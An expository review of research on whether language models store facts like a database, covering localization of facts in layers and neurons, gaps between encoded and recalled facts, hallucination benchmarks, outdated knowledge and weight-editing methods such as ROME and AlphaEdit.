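Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, found something similar for whole layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They pass the vector for Merkel's name through only a few chosen layers, and fill the layers in between with activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answers "German" and not "English", it did not need the skipped layers. In the paper's illustration, the search for the layers it does need can jump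 straight to layer 4 and from there to layer 8. Most facts needed more than one layer, and the necessary layers were often not adjacent. For most facts, at least one other set of layers, usually deeper and longer, produced the same answer, so disabling the first set would not guarantee that the fact was gone.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) goes further and argues that feed-forward layers store no knowledge, only "token expression patterns", which do not correspond to facts or linguistic categories. This view fits what the graduate students found in Geva and colleagues' study. It is hard to test, though, because a sufficiently specific pattern (text about France's capital, followed by "Paris") would be difficult to tell apart from a fact.

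One recent paper, however, found evidence that a model's recall about an entity can depend on a single neuron. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one person or place whatever the prompt asks about them. They took the best candidate for each of 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers. Setting the Barack Obama cell to minus three times its normal activation cut the model's recall score for Obama from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppressing the cell caused a similarly selective loss for 131 of the 200 entities. Most spellings of Obama's name led back to the same neuron.

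Yona and colleagues also replaced names with the letter X and activated the matching cell at that position. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name. With the right cell active, the correct answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's cell. They tuned the strength of the activation for each entity, so 63.3% probably overstates the effect a little. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

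An entity cell is a single point of control, but it resembles an index entry more than a record. It helps the model identify Obama as the subject of the text, and the rest of the network then has to supply his spouse or birthplace. Suppressing the cell damages many facts about him together, so nobody could use it to correct only one.

### The best case for the database reading

In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (November 2025), Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford built feed-forward networks that store facts by design. They start with a list of input vectors, such as one for "France", each paired with an output vector, such as one for "Paris". The first half of the network, the encoder, turns each input into a short code whose length grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The second half, the decoder, expands the code into an approximation of the right output. A short code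 is enough because the approximation only has to be closer to "Paris" than to any other answer. For $F$ facts, the network needs on the order of $F \log F$ parameters, in line with the counting bound for arbitrary facts.

A one-layer transformer learned to use such a network and recalled more than 99% of the facts in an artificial task. Dugan and colleagues then replaced a transformer's fact-storing network with one that contained different facts. The transformer produced the new facts without further training, and its prediction loss on other tokens changed by less than 3%. (The networks in this swap came from ordinary gradient training, not from the explicit construction.) This is very close to replacing a database file, so premise 2 can only be a claim about what ordinary training produces, not about every possible transformer.

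To make the swap work, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections, which normally let information bypass the feed-forward network. They also had to hold some of the attention weights fixed, because the transformer could otherwise have stored facts in them too. They expect that later work can relax these restrictions. But if a one-layer transformer has to be prevented from storing facts outside its feed-forward network, there is little reason to expect a standard model with dozens of layers to keep them in one block.

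In a video from April 2026, Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, argues that standard models literally are graph databases, in which entities are nodes and relations are the links between them. His open-source tool, LARQL, converts a model's feed-forward weights into a searchable index of neurons, which he calls features. It separates the vector that determines when a feature fires from the vector the feature adds to the output. The README in the *LARQL* repository on GitHub gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. A query for "France" returns Paris as its capital (from layer 27), French as its language (layer 24), Europe as its continent (layer 25) and Spain as a neighbour (layer 18).

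*LLMs Are Databases* (2026), daax-dev's summary of the video, lists queries that select by relation, such as every link from France labelled "borders". Hay also wrote vectors into an unused feature to add the made-up fact that the capital of Atlantis is Poseidon. The model then answered "Poseidon" with 99.98% confidence, and its score for Paris as the capital of France was still 81%. According to the website Axorum, Hay later demonstrated a 26-billion-parameter model running with attention on a laptop and the feed-forward weights on remote servers.

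Hay has shown that a person can read some associations in a real model's weights and look them up by relation. The coverage is thin, however. According to daax-dev, probes had confirmed 1,785 of about 348,000 features, or roughly 0.5%. The README's example lists only Spain as a neighbour of France, whereas a geographical database would also list Belgium, Germany and the rest. One feature in layer 26 fires for Australia, Italy, Germany and Spain, so changing it could affect all four. Hay says that "One feature can't tell you what the capital of France is", and that the answer takes attention-weighted features across all 34 layers.

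More importantly, these lookups don't test whether the model's own answers depend on the entry that LARQL returns. Testing that would require deleting the Paris feature and then asking the model about France's capital in several different ways. Axorum adds that Hay had used only direct questions to test the facts he inserted, and that interpretability researchers did not appear to have examined the work yet. Moving the feed-forward weights to another machine doesn't help locate a fact either, because all the layers move together, whatever they contain.

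### One fact in six question formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether facts in a model have the other property of a database entry, that every query about a fact reads the same record. They reasoned that if a model has one record for France's capital, then once it learns the fact, it should be able to use it in every question format it can handle.

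Their first study followed OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers publish checkpoints, or saved copies from different stages of training. Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 of these on 230 facts, with 46 facts for each of five relations: countries' capitals, countries' official languages, the countries where landmarks are, the cities where companies have their headquarters, and the instruments musicians play. They asked about each fact in six formats:

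- continuing a sentence;
- filling in a blank;
- answering an open question;
- choosing the right answer from four;
- choosing the wrong answer from two;
- judging whether a statement is true.

Each format had ten wordings. A fact counted as learned in a format once the probability of the right answer, adjusted for guessing and averaged over the wordings, exceeded 0.6. A format counted as learned once the model had learned at least 25% of the facts in it. If $E(f,t)$ is the first checkpoint at which the model has learned fact $f$ in format $t$, a shared record predicts

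$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

where $E(f,\bar t)$ is the first checkpoint at which it has learned the fact in any other format, and $E(\cdot,t)$ is the first at which it has learned the format. The model could handle four-way multiple choice from about step 99,000 of training, for instance. If it could already complete "The capital of France is" by then, it should also have been able to pick Paris from a list.

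Elhelo and colleagues excluded fact-format pairs that could not test the prediction, such as those pairing a fact with the format in which it first appeared. In 47.9% of the remaining 1,031 pairs, the fact had not appeared in that format by the predicted checkpoint. The figure was 50.3% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Facts the model first learned by producing an answer were much more likely to carry over to other formats than facts it first learned by choosing an answer.

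The prediction is strict, which probably inflates these failure rates. When a format first counts as learned, the model may still be missing three quarters of the facts in it, and each missing fact that it knows in another format counts as a failure. So does a fact that crosses the threshold one checkpoint late. The failure rates therefore don't mean that the model never learned those facts in the other format. For the larger model, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 lowered the failure rate to 33.5%, but also left fewer pairs to test.

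Elhelo and colleagues also ran a statistical test that avoids the thresholds. If the only differences were that some facts are better known and some formats are harder, changing the format would shift the log-probability of every answer by the same amount. Instead, the shift differed between facts at every checkpoint. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variance. But a single record of each fact could also produce this result if a harder format lowers the log-probability of faintly stored facts much more than that of well-known ones.

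### Removing a fact from one format

The second study examined trained models, mainly OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. For each fact in each format, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, a list of neurons and attention heads to switch off. Training rewarded masks that met four conditions, given here for France's capital as an open question:

1. Switching off the chosen components makes the model fail the open question about France's capital.
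2. If the prompt has "xx" in place of "France", pasting in the activations those components had for the original prompt restores the answer "Paris".
3. Neither intervention affects France's capital in other formats, or other countries' capitals as open questions.
4. The mask contains as few components as possible.

The researchers then tested the masks on wordings they had held back. In a representative case, which tested OLMo-2-7B on countries' official languages, removing the components cut accuracy by 29 to 89% on the targeted fact and format and changed it by at most 8% everywhere else. Pasting in the activations recovered 69 to 102% of the accuracy lost when the name was missing. The pattern held across all five relations, and in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the two relations tested there. Separation was less clean when the model had to choose or judge an answer than when it had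 to produce one.

The same masks gave an interesting result when the model reasoned in writing before it answered, a technique called chain of thought. These figures are for landmarks and their countries in Gemma 2 9B:

| Components removed | Fall in accuracy, direct answer | Fall in accuracy, written reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Those for the format of the question | 20–72% | 12–30% |
| Those for another format (the most damaging one for each fact) | at most 8% | 11–31% |

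Reasoning made up for much of the damage to the components a question normally relies on, but it made the model more vulnerable to damage elsewhere. Elhelo and colleagues conclude that written reasoning draws on the components for several formats. This seems plausible, since a model that writes "this landmark is in Egypt" before choosing option 3 has in effect answered an open question first. A fact may therefore look erased in a test that uses one format but come back when the model reasons.

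### Could several formats share one record?

Elhelo and colleagues' results count against the alternative explanation that the model has one record for France's capital and a separate mechanism for reading it out in each format. They argue that if this were true, removing the record would damage the fact in every format, and removing a readout mechanism would damage every fact in that format. Their masks had neither effect. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, with one general mechanism for open questions, another for multiple choice and so on.

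The experiment doesn't rule out readouts that are specific to a fact. Early layers might produce "Paris" from one set of weights, while a few later neurons pass it on for open questions and others pass it on for multiple choice. Switching off the first group of later neurons would then make the model fail only the open question about France, as in the experiment. The test with pasted activations can't exclude this, because neurons that only relay "Paris" also carry it during the normal run from which the researchers copied the activations. Elhelo and colleagues argue that a readout tied to one fact already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction doesn't affect their conclusion. That is fair for their claim that knowledge and question format are intertwined. But the distinction matters a great deal to anyone who wants to correct a fact, because a single change to a shared record upstream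 could reach every format.

The way Elhelo and colleagues separated the masks could also have shaped the result. In the main experiment, a neuron already in the mask for one format could not be in the mask for another. They repeated the search without this rule and the masks still barely overlapped, with an average ratio of shared to total neurons of 0.05. Two masks of 100 neurons each would then share about ten, compared with fewer than one if the neurons were chosen at random from the same layers. So the rule did not create the separation, but the third training condition might have. It penalises any component that the fact also needs in other formats, so the search would avoid a shared record. An entity cell like the one for Obama would incur the same penalty, so the two studies are compatible.

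The kind of fact tested is more of a limitation than the number. The training study used about a thousand pairs, so chance alone could hardly explain a failure rate near one half. But all the relations are simple, and the weight study kept only facts that the model answered well in every format, which left 22 in the representative case (training the masks took about five hours of GPU time per fact). Such facts probably appeared in the training text in many forms, so we would most expect to find duplicates of them in the weights. A fact about someone like Duarte, who is mentioned in a couple of press releases, might leave a single weak trace or none. The separation did not fade between 7 and 27 billion parameters, but the largest models today are far bigger.

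Two experiments would help distinguish the accounts. One is to reverse the search by looking for components whose removal damages recall of France's capital in five formats but spares other facts about France, and then to test the sixth format. The sixth should also fail if the formats share a record, and survive if their records are separate. The other is to teach a new fact in only one format to a model that has thoroughly mastered all six. If the record is shared, the fact should become available in the other five at about the same time. If it does not, anyone correcting Duarte's employer in the weights would have to correct it separately for each way of asking, and would need to know all of them.

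## Whether stored facts can be retrieved on demand

Scattered storage would not matter to users if a model always gave the right answer, just as people who query a database don't need to know that its software often spreads a table over several disks. But according to premise 3, a model does not reliably return the facts its weights encode, cannot reliably list them, and does not reliably report that a fact is absent. Razniewski and colleagues argued this from a handful of GPT-3's mistakes. Later measurements on newer models support the premise strongly for listing and less strongly for answering.

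### Facts a model stores but does not return

When a model answers wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to produce it. An accuracy score can't distinguish the two. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test that can. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and had a language model write ten prompts about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. Its ten prompts were:

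- two that supply the Wikipedia passage leading up to Paterson's name, one for the model to continue and one that ends in a question;
- two questions that ask for the bassist without the passage, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one conversational;
- two questions that name Paterson and ask for the band;
- multiple-choice versions of these four questions.

Each model answered every prompt eight times. The grade $g(q)$ of a prompt is the share of right answers among those that were clearly right or wrong. For a fact $f$, Calderon and colleagues then define

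$$\text{encoded: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for at least one } q \in \mathcal{E}_f \qquad\quad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f$$

where $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains the two prompts with the passage and $Q_f$ contains the four open questions. They tested 13 models with and without "thinking", meaning that the model writes intermediate text before its answer. The encoding test always ran without thinking, so that a model couldn't work out an answer it had not stored. These are the results for six of the models:

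| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 26 to 34% of all the facts but could not recall them without thinking. With thinking, this share fell to 11 to 12%. Larger models mainly store more facts. As the Gemma 3 models increased from 1 to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, but the share they had encoded and could not recall even with thinking rose from 13% to 32%. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Google's summary of the study, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that better use of stored knowledge may now improve factual accuracy more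 than larger models or more data would.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a model needs one success out of two to encode a fact but four out of four to know it. Of the facts GPT-5 had encoded, it could answer both questions in the original direction for 82.9%, both reversed questions for 74%, and all four for about 65%. If knowing a fact required only the two questions in the original direction, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 fails to recall would drop from 35% to 17%. The published figures therefore suggest that roughly half of the gap depends on counting the reversed questions. Counting them makes sense when comparing a model with a database, because a directory can find both Duarte's employer and the people who work at Halden Marine from the same entries. For someone who wants a chatbot to answer ordinary questions, the 17% figure is more relevant.

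Even the 17% may include some facts that GPT-5 never stored. The passages in the encoding test are typically about 100 words long, and details such as a band's city and decade could help a model guess a name. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable answers. They also found that frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.99. This rules out lucky guesses, but not guesses that a model makes consistently.

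The choice of facts limits the result more than the definitions do. Developers almost certainly train on Wikipedia, and the researchers removed every fact that could change over time and every question for which a web search gave several answers. They would have excluded a question about Duarte's employer because the answer can change, and probably also because a search would give several answers. When a fact has changed, the training text may well contain both the old value and the new one, so recall of the current value is probably worse than the figures in the table.

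Rewording a question made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This is compatible with the differences Elhelo and colleagues reported between question formats, because each of the 104 comparisons kept the format the same. The comparisons seem to use success rates over the whole set of facts, so they could miss a case where some facts are retrieved only with the first wording and an equal number only with the second.

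### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Among models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. This is a little surprising, because recalling a fact such as the name of a band's bassist takes no reasoning. Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations.

One is that thinking makes the answers more varied, which raises the chance that at least one of the eight is right. But the answers of these models became more consistently correct, and extra variety could not produce that. Another is that the model infers the answer from other facts it has stored. In that case, thinking should also help with facts the model has not encoded, and it recovered at most 20% of those. (This evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that has not encoded a fact about an obscure band may also lack the related facts it would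 need for the inference.)

They favour the explanation that the model writes down related details, such as where the band came from, and that these make the stored answer easier to produce. If they are right, these details help in roughly the same way as the Wikipedia passage supplied in the encoding test. The benefit seems to depend on training. The Gemma 3 models, which thought only because they were prompted to, were more likely to produce at least one right answer but gave right answers less consistently.

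Frontier models could recall 10 to 20% of the facts only with thinking. A developer can pay for thinking on every question or try to predict which questions need it. Calderon and colleagues leave that prediction as an open problem.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failed more often for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But it directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones it had encoded. Thinking narrowed this gap from 21 points to 12.5.

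Earlier researchers mostly attributed poor performance on rare facts to models lacking the capacity to store them. For frontier models and Wikipedia facts, that now looks like the smaller part of the problem. But even a subject with a little-read Wikipedia page is far better documented than most people. Nearly everyone in a firm's directory has no page, and when a model fails to recall a fact about one of them, it probably never stored that fact.

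The trouble with reversed questions is known as the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues, who documented it, found that a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fails to answer "What is B?". One common explanation is that a model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. Training on a sentence that names Love and Money before Bobby Paterson makes Paterson's name more likely after the band's, but it doesn't teach the model to produce the band's name after Paterson's. The model can learn that only from sentences that name Paterson first.

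The reversal curse is fairly mild in Calderon and colleagues' results. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse, and thinking cut this difference from 9 points to 2. In the multiple-choice versions, reversed questions were no harder than the others, and nine of the 13 models scored higher on them. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

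That conclusion seems too strong. A multiple-choice question about Paterson's band gives the model the name Love and Money, along with three other bands. The model can then recall the bassist of each band, which is the direction it learned, and choose the band that matches. A model with purely one-way associations would pass this test too. Thinking could work the same way if the model writes down some candidate bands and checks each one. The experiment still shows that the weights contain enough information to identify the answer, which is useful to anyone who already has a short list of candidates.

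### Right answers among the runners-up

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, looked in a model's output probabilities for facts it fails to state. A model asked for the capital of Washington State may answer "Seattle" while also giving "Olympia" a high probability. Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the right answer appears among the $k$ most likely tokens. On questions from DBpedia, a knowledge base derived from Wikipedia, the right answer was Llama 3 8B's most likely token 17.2% of the time and among its top five 57.9% of the time.

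The matching rule probably inflates the second figure. A token counts as a hit if it shares three consecutive letters with the right answer, so "Johnson" would match "Paterson". With $k$ set to 100, Llama 3 8B also scored higher than the much larger Llama 3 70B on questions about popular films (69.7% to 56.9%), which is strange for a measure of knowledge.

Another experiment by Tao and colleagues is more convincing because it scored the answers the models actually gave. The prompts allowed a model to reply "unsure", and the researchers then blocked the tokens that lead to that reply. On the most popular DBpedia subjects, Llama 3 70B's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0%. Most of the other models gained between 1 and 8 points. The models had evidently declined some questions they could answer correctly. But blocking "unsure" also forces a model to guess whenever it would have declined, and at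 23% accuracy most of Llama's answers are still not correct. The lower-ranked answers aren't much use by themselves either, because the probabilities don't show that "Olympia" is the right one.

### Listing what the weights contain

A model has no command that lists the facts it stores, so researchers have to extract them one question at a time. GPTKB, a 2025 project, asked a model for triples about one subject, then about each new subject in the answers, until it had 101 million triples on 2.9 million subjects.

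Razniewski, who had co-written the 2021 critique and also worked on GPTKB, then moved from triples to whole articles. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles without any search:

1. The model writes an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marks related subjects as links.
2. Software merges links that refer to the same subject, such as "Deutschland" and "Germany", and the model helps to discard generic ones such as "engineer".
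3. Each remaining subject joins a queue, and the model writes an article on it with links of its own.

To check the result, Saeed and Razniewski randomly sampled 1,000 articles, 567 of which were about subjects with their own Wikipedia pages. They split each of these 567 articles into up to ten claims, and a second model compared each claim with the Wikipedia page. The page supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and had too little evidence to judge the other 30.5%. In a separate check, a human annotator agreed with about nine in ten of the second model's "supported" and "insufficient evidence" verdicts.

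Saeed and Razniewski lean towards reading the unsettled 30.5% of claims as real knowledge that Wikipedia doesn't cover. *LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a later paper about the project's website, is more cautious and accepts that they could be either obscure knowledge or plausible invention. The cautious reading is better, because a page can contradict a claim only if it covers the same detail, and an invented detail about a minor engineer will rarely clash with a short page. The true error rate is therefore probably above 1.2%. However, the check used only the subject's own page, so a true claim that appears elsewhere on Wikipedia would also count as unsettled.

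The project mainly aimed to challenge the impression of models' knowledge that fixed question sets give. The best-known models score above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the gap between those scores and the project's 68.4% to availability bias, because people who write test questions ask about whatever comes to mind, which tends to be what the training text covers best. MMLU isn't an ideal comparison, because a model can score well on four-option questions with less knowledge than it needs to write an article.

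Their own data provide a fairer comparison. For articles on the subjects of Wikipedia's 1,000 most-edited pages, 86.0% of claims were supported. In the million-article collection, the share was 84.6% for subjects two links away from Vannevar Bush and 56.0% for subjects six links away. Questions only about famous subjects would therefore give a flattering result. Some of this decline must come from Wikipedia itself, because its pages on obscure subjects are usually shorter and so confirm fewer claims. For subjects with no Wikipedia page, a search of 133 selected websites supported 57.6% of the claims, but it found usable evidence for only 72% of those subjects.

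The million articles are also an incomplete list. The run stopped with subjects still in the queue, and a fact missing from an article may still be in the weights. Saeed and Razniewski also had DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B write their own encyclopedias, again starting with Bush, and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of the three models. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. They interpret this low overlap as a real difference in what the models know. The overlap could also reflect which links each model tends to include, since 120,000 subjects may be a small part of what any of them could write about.

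The software also treats two towns called Dresden as one subject if the model's text doesn't distinguish them, because the text has no identifier like the key of a database record. After spending about $3,500, Saeed and Razniewski had a very large sample of what GPT-5-mini could produce, but they could not tell how much was missing. A company that needed to find everything a model had stored about Ines Duarte could not rely on this method.

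### Reporting that there is no record

In *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) defined a reliable knowledge base partly by whether it admits what it does not know. For facts a model should have met in training, they subtracted the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, so that guessing gains nothing on average when the model is as likely to be wrong as right. For facts it could not have met, they wanted it to decline to answer. They tested this with 3,000 questions written from 20 templates. Some were about the future, such as who will lead a given country in 2040, and others were about people with randomly generated names.

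They also wanted a model to repeat its correct answers and to waver on its wrong ones. The second half of this sounds odd, but asking again exposes a wrong answer only if the answer changes. To measure it, they gave the model 20 multiple-choice questions that each included its original answer, and counted how often it chose that answer again. If a model declines a share $U$ of the unanswerable questions and sticks to its inventions with an average consistency $C$, its score is

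$$1 - (1 - U)\,C$$

A model that invents answers to 40% of the questions and repeats them half the time scores $1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$.

Among the 26 models tested, the larger ones invented more answers and repeated them more consistently. Further training could teach a model to decline to answer, but it often also led the model to answer fewer questions about familiar facts correctly. All of these models date from before mid-2024, and the strongest are from the generation of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Results since then are much better.

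Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the same subtraction in its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark consists of difficult factual questions about law, health, business, software and other fields. Each model gets a net score from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining to answer. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro led a leaderboard that the company published in 2026, with a score of 33. By 27 October 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a revised and slightly harder set of questions, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 54 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026).

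Similar net scores can come from very different behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. That leaves only 10% that it declined or answered in part. For Gemini 4 Carbon, Artificial Analysis gives a hallucination rate of 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. If $a$ is its accuracy, then

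$$a - 0.11\,(1 - a) = 0.54$$

which gives about 59% right and 5% wrong, with the rest declined or partly right. Roughly one in four of Claude Fable 5.1's definite answers was wrong, compared with one in fourteen for Gemini 4 Carbon. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has a hallucination rate of just 4%.

Developers can now choose a model that usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, so the last part of premise 3 is much weaker than it was for GPT-3. One error in every fourteen answers would still be too many for a directory, although these questions are deliberately hard and an ordinary set would produce fewer errors.

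Language models also remain weaker on knowledge than on reasoning. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 very difficult exam questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both answered 78% of the reasoning questions correctly, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two halves may not be equally hard.

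Monperrus (2026), a researcher at the Swedish university KTH, ran a test closer to the case of Ines Duarte. It checked what 29 models wrote about Monperrus's own life. Several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. The result is encouraging, but the test covers only one person, and a model can avoid inventing things by writing very little.

A model's refusal also carries less information than a database's empty result. If the directory returns nothing for Duarte, she is not in it, but a model that declines to answer may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. The same question might succeed with thinking or with a more helpful passage in the prompt. A refusal also doesn't show whether an answer exists, whereas Wikidata explicitly records "no value" for Turing's spouse.

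## Changing and deleting facts in the weights

When a company appoints a new chief executive, a model with frozen weights keeps naming the old one. In *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) tested 24 models from 2019 to 2024 for such errors. They asked about 130 facts that change over time, including the heads of companies, and reworded the questions to see whether the answers stayed the same. The models were both inaccurate and inconsistent, partly because the training text combines snapshots from different dates and the training procedure doesn't mark when one statement replaces another.

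Those models are too old to show how current ones behave, but a recent test on a single event found the same kind of problem. On 1 July 2025 Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models on the reform and found that at least 20 had learned of it. When asked which province an old address is in, 14 of these 20 gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. The weights evidently held both sets of provinces, and without a date the models mostly used the old one.

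The question may have encouraged this, because an old address contains names that occur mainly in old documents. "Who runs Corvo Energy?" contains no such clue. Phan and Nguyen cite work by Hossain and colleagues on people who hold official positions. When models had learned both an older and a newer holder, they favoured the older one in only 4 to 10% of cases. That is probably a better guide to questions about company heads. Still, training on newer text can add a new value without removing the old one, whereas a database write would replace it.

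Asking a model how confident it is won't reveal which facts have expired. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,511 questions by whether the answer had changed since each model's training ended. Existing checks based on uncertainty or consistency were barely better than chance at telling the two groups apart. A simple classifier using the models' internal vectors scored 0.80 to 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Since the weights can't contain events after training, the classifier probably detects the kinds of facts that tend to change. Software could use it to decide when to look something up, but it doesn't supply the new value.

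### How ROME changes one fact

Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact. The best-known method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 alongside their causal tracing experiments. Suppose that Corvo Energy replaces its chief executive, Pavel Lind (also fictional), with Ines Duarte, but the model's weights still encode Lind as chief executive. ROME changes a single matrix $W$, the second matrix of one feed-forward network in the middle layers. It treats $W$ as a memory that maps a key vector $k$ to a value vector $Wk$.

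1. Run the model on several short texts that end in "Corvo Energy". Average the vectors that $W$ receives at the last token of the name. The average is the key $k_*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that would make the model complete "The chief executive of Corvo Energy is" with "Ines Duarte". An extra term in the calculation discourages changes to what the model predicts about Corvo Energy in general.
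3. Estimate a matrix $C$ from the keys that $W$ receives on a large sample of ordinary text. It records which directions those keys commonly use.
4. Replace $W$ with

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, so the matrix now returns the new value for Corvo Energy. For any other key $k$, the output shifts in proportion to $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k$, which is small for most keys but not guaranteed to be zero. The key identifies the company, not the question about its chief executive, so $v_*$ has to preserve everything else this layer contributes about Corvo Energy.

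MEMIT, a follow-up from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts in one batch. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change to directions in which the keys for existing knowledge have almost no component.

### What happens to rephrased, implied and unrelated questions

Researchers test whether an edit applies to every question about a fact and leaves other facts unchanged, as a database write would. They ask the question used in the edit, a rephrased version, questions whose answers follow from the new fact, and unrelated questions. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) ran these tests in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, letting the models answer freely and using a second model to grade the answers.

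The table gives their scores out of 100 for an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The questions in the left column are only examples of each type. SCR leaves the weights unchanged, stores the updates as text and retrieves the relevant one into the context.

| Question | Unedited | ROME, one edit | ROME, successive edits | AlphaEdit, successive edits | SCR, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
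| Edited: "Who is the chief executive of Corvo Energy?" | 3 | 36 | 1 | 46 | 90 |
| Rephrased: "Who runs Corvo Energy?" | 3 | 42 | 0 | 35 | 90 |
| Implied: "Which company does Ines Duarte run?" | 4.4 | 18 | 0 | 7.6 | 45.3 |
| Unrelated: "When was London's clock tower built?" | 15.5 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 15.5 |

One ROME edit succeeded about a third of the time, and half as often on implied questions. The score on unrelated questions fell from the unedited model's 15.5 to 3, a loss of about four fifths. After successive edits, almost nothing worked. AlphaEdit did much better on the edited facts, but its score on implied questions was barely above the unedited model's. A user could learn that Duarte runs Corvo Energy and then get no answer, or a wrong one, when asking which company Duarte runs. Even with the update in its context, the model answered fewer than half of the implied questions, so some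 of this difficulty is not caused by editing weights. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found the same gap for both routes, with high success on the edited fact and much lower accuracy on multi-step questions.

Reasoning models may be particularly hard to edit. Ren and colleagues describe cases in which the edited model produced the right next word, but its written reasoning then returned to the outdated fact. Elhelo and colleagues' experiments with different question formats suggest that written reasoning can draw on copies of a fact that the edit missed, which would explain these cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, AlphaEdit scored 69 on the edited questions but only 9 on implied ones.

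Ren and colleagues also propose a reason why a small change should spread. A layer's vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. If $\sigma_k$ measures the variation along direction $k$ in a sample of $n$ inputs, and an edit shifts the vector by $c_k$ along it, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

A shift that is negligible in a direction where the signal is normally large can exceed the normal signal in a direction where it is small. If every edit pushes the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. In the experiments, larger distortion was associated with worse scores for ROME and MEMIT, while AlphaEdit showed no significant relationship. The association doesn't establish that distortion causes failure, because both would increase with the number of edits even if neither caused the other.

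### Why the early results looked better

Papers on editing used to report success rates near 100%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on questions that the models had answered wrongly. When they edited Llama 2 7B one fact at a time, it answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with about 96% under the usual tests.

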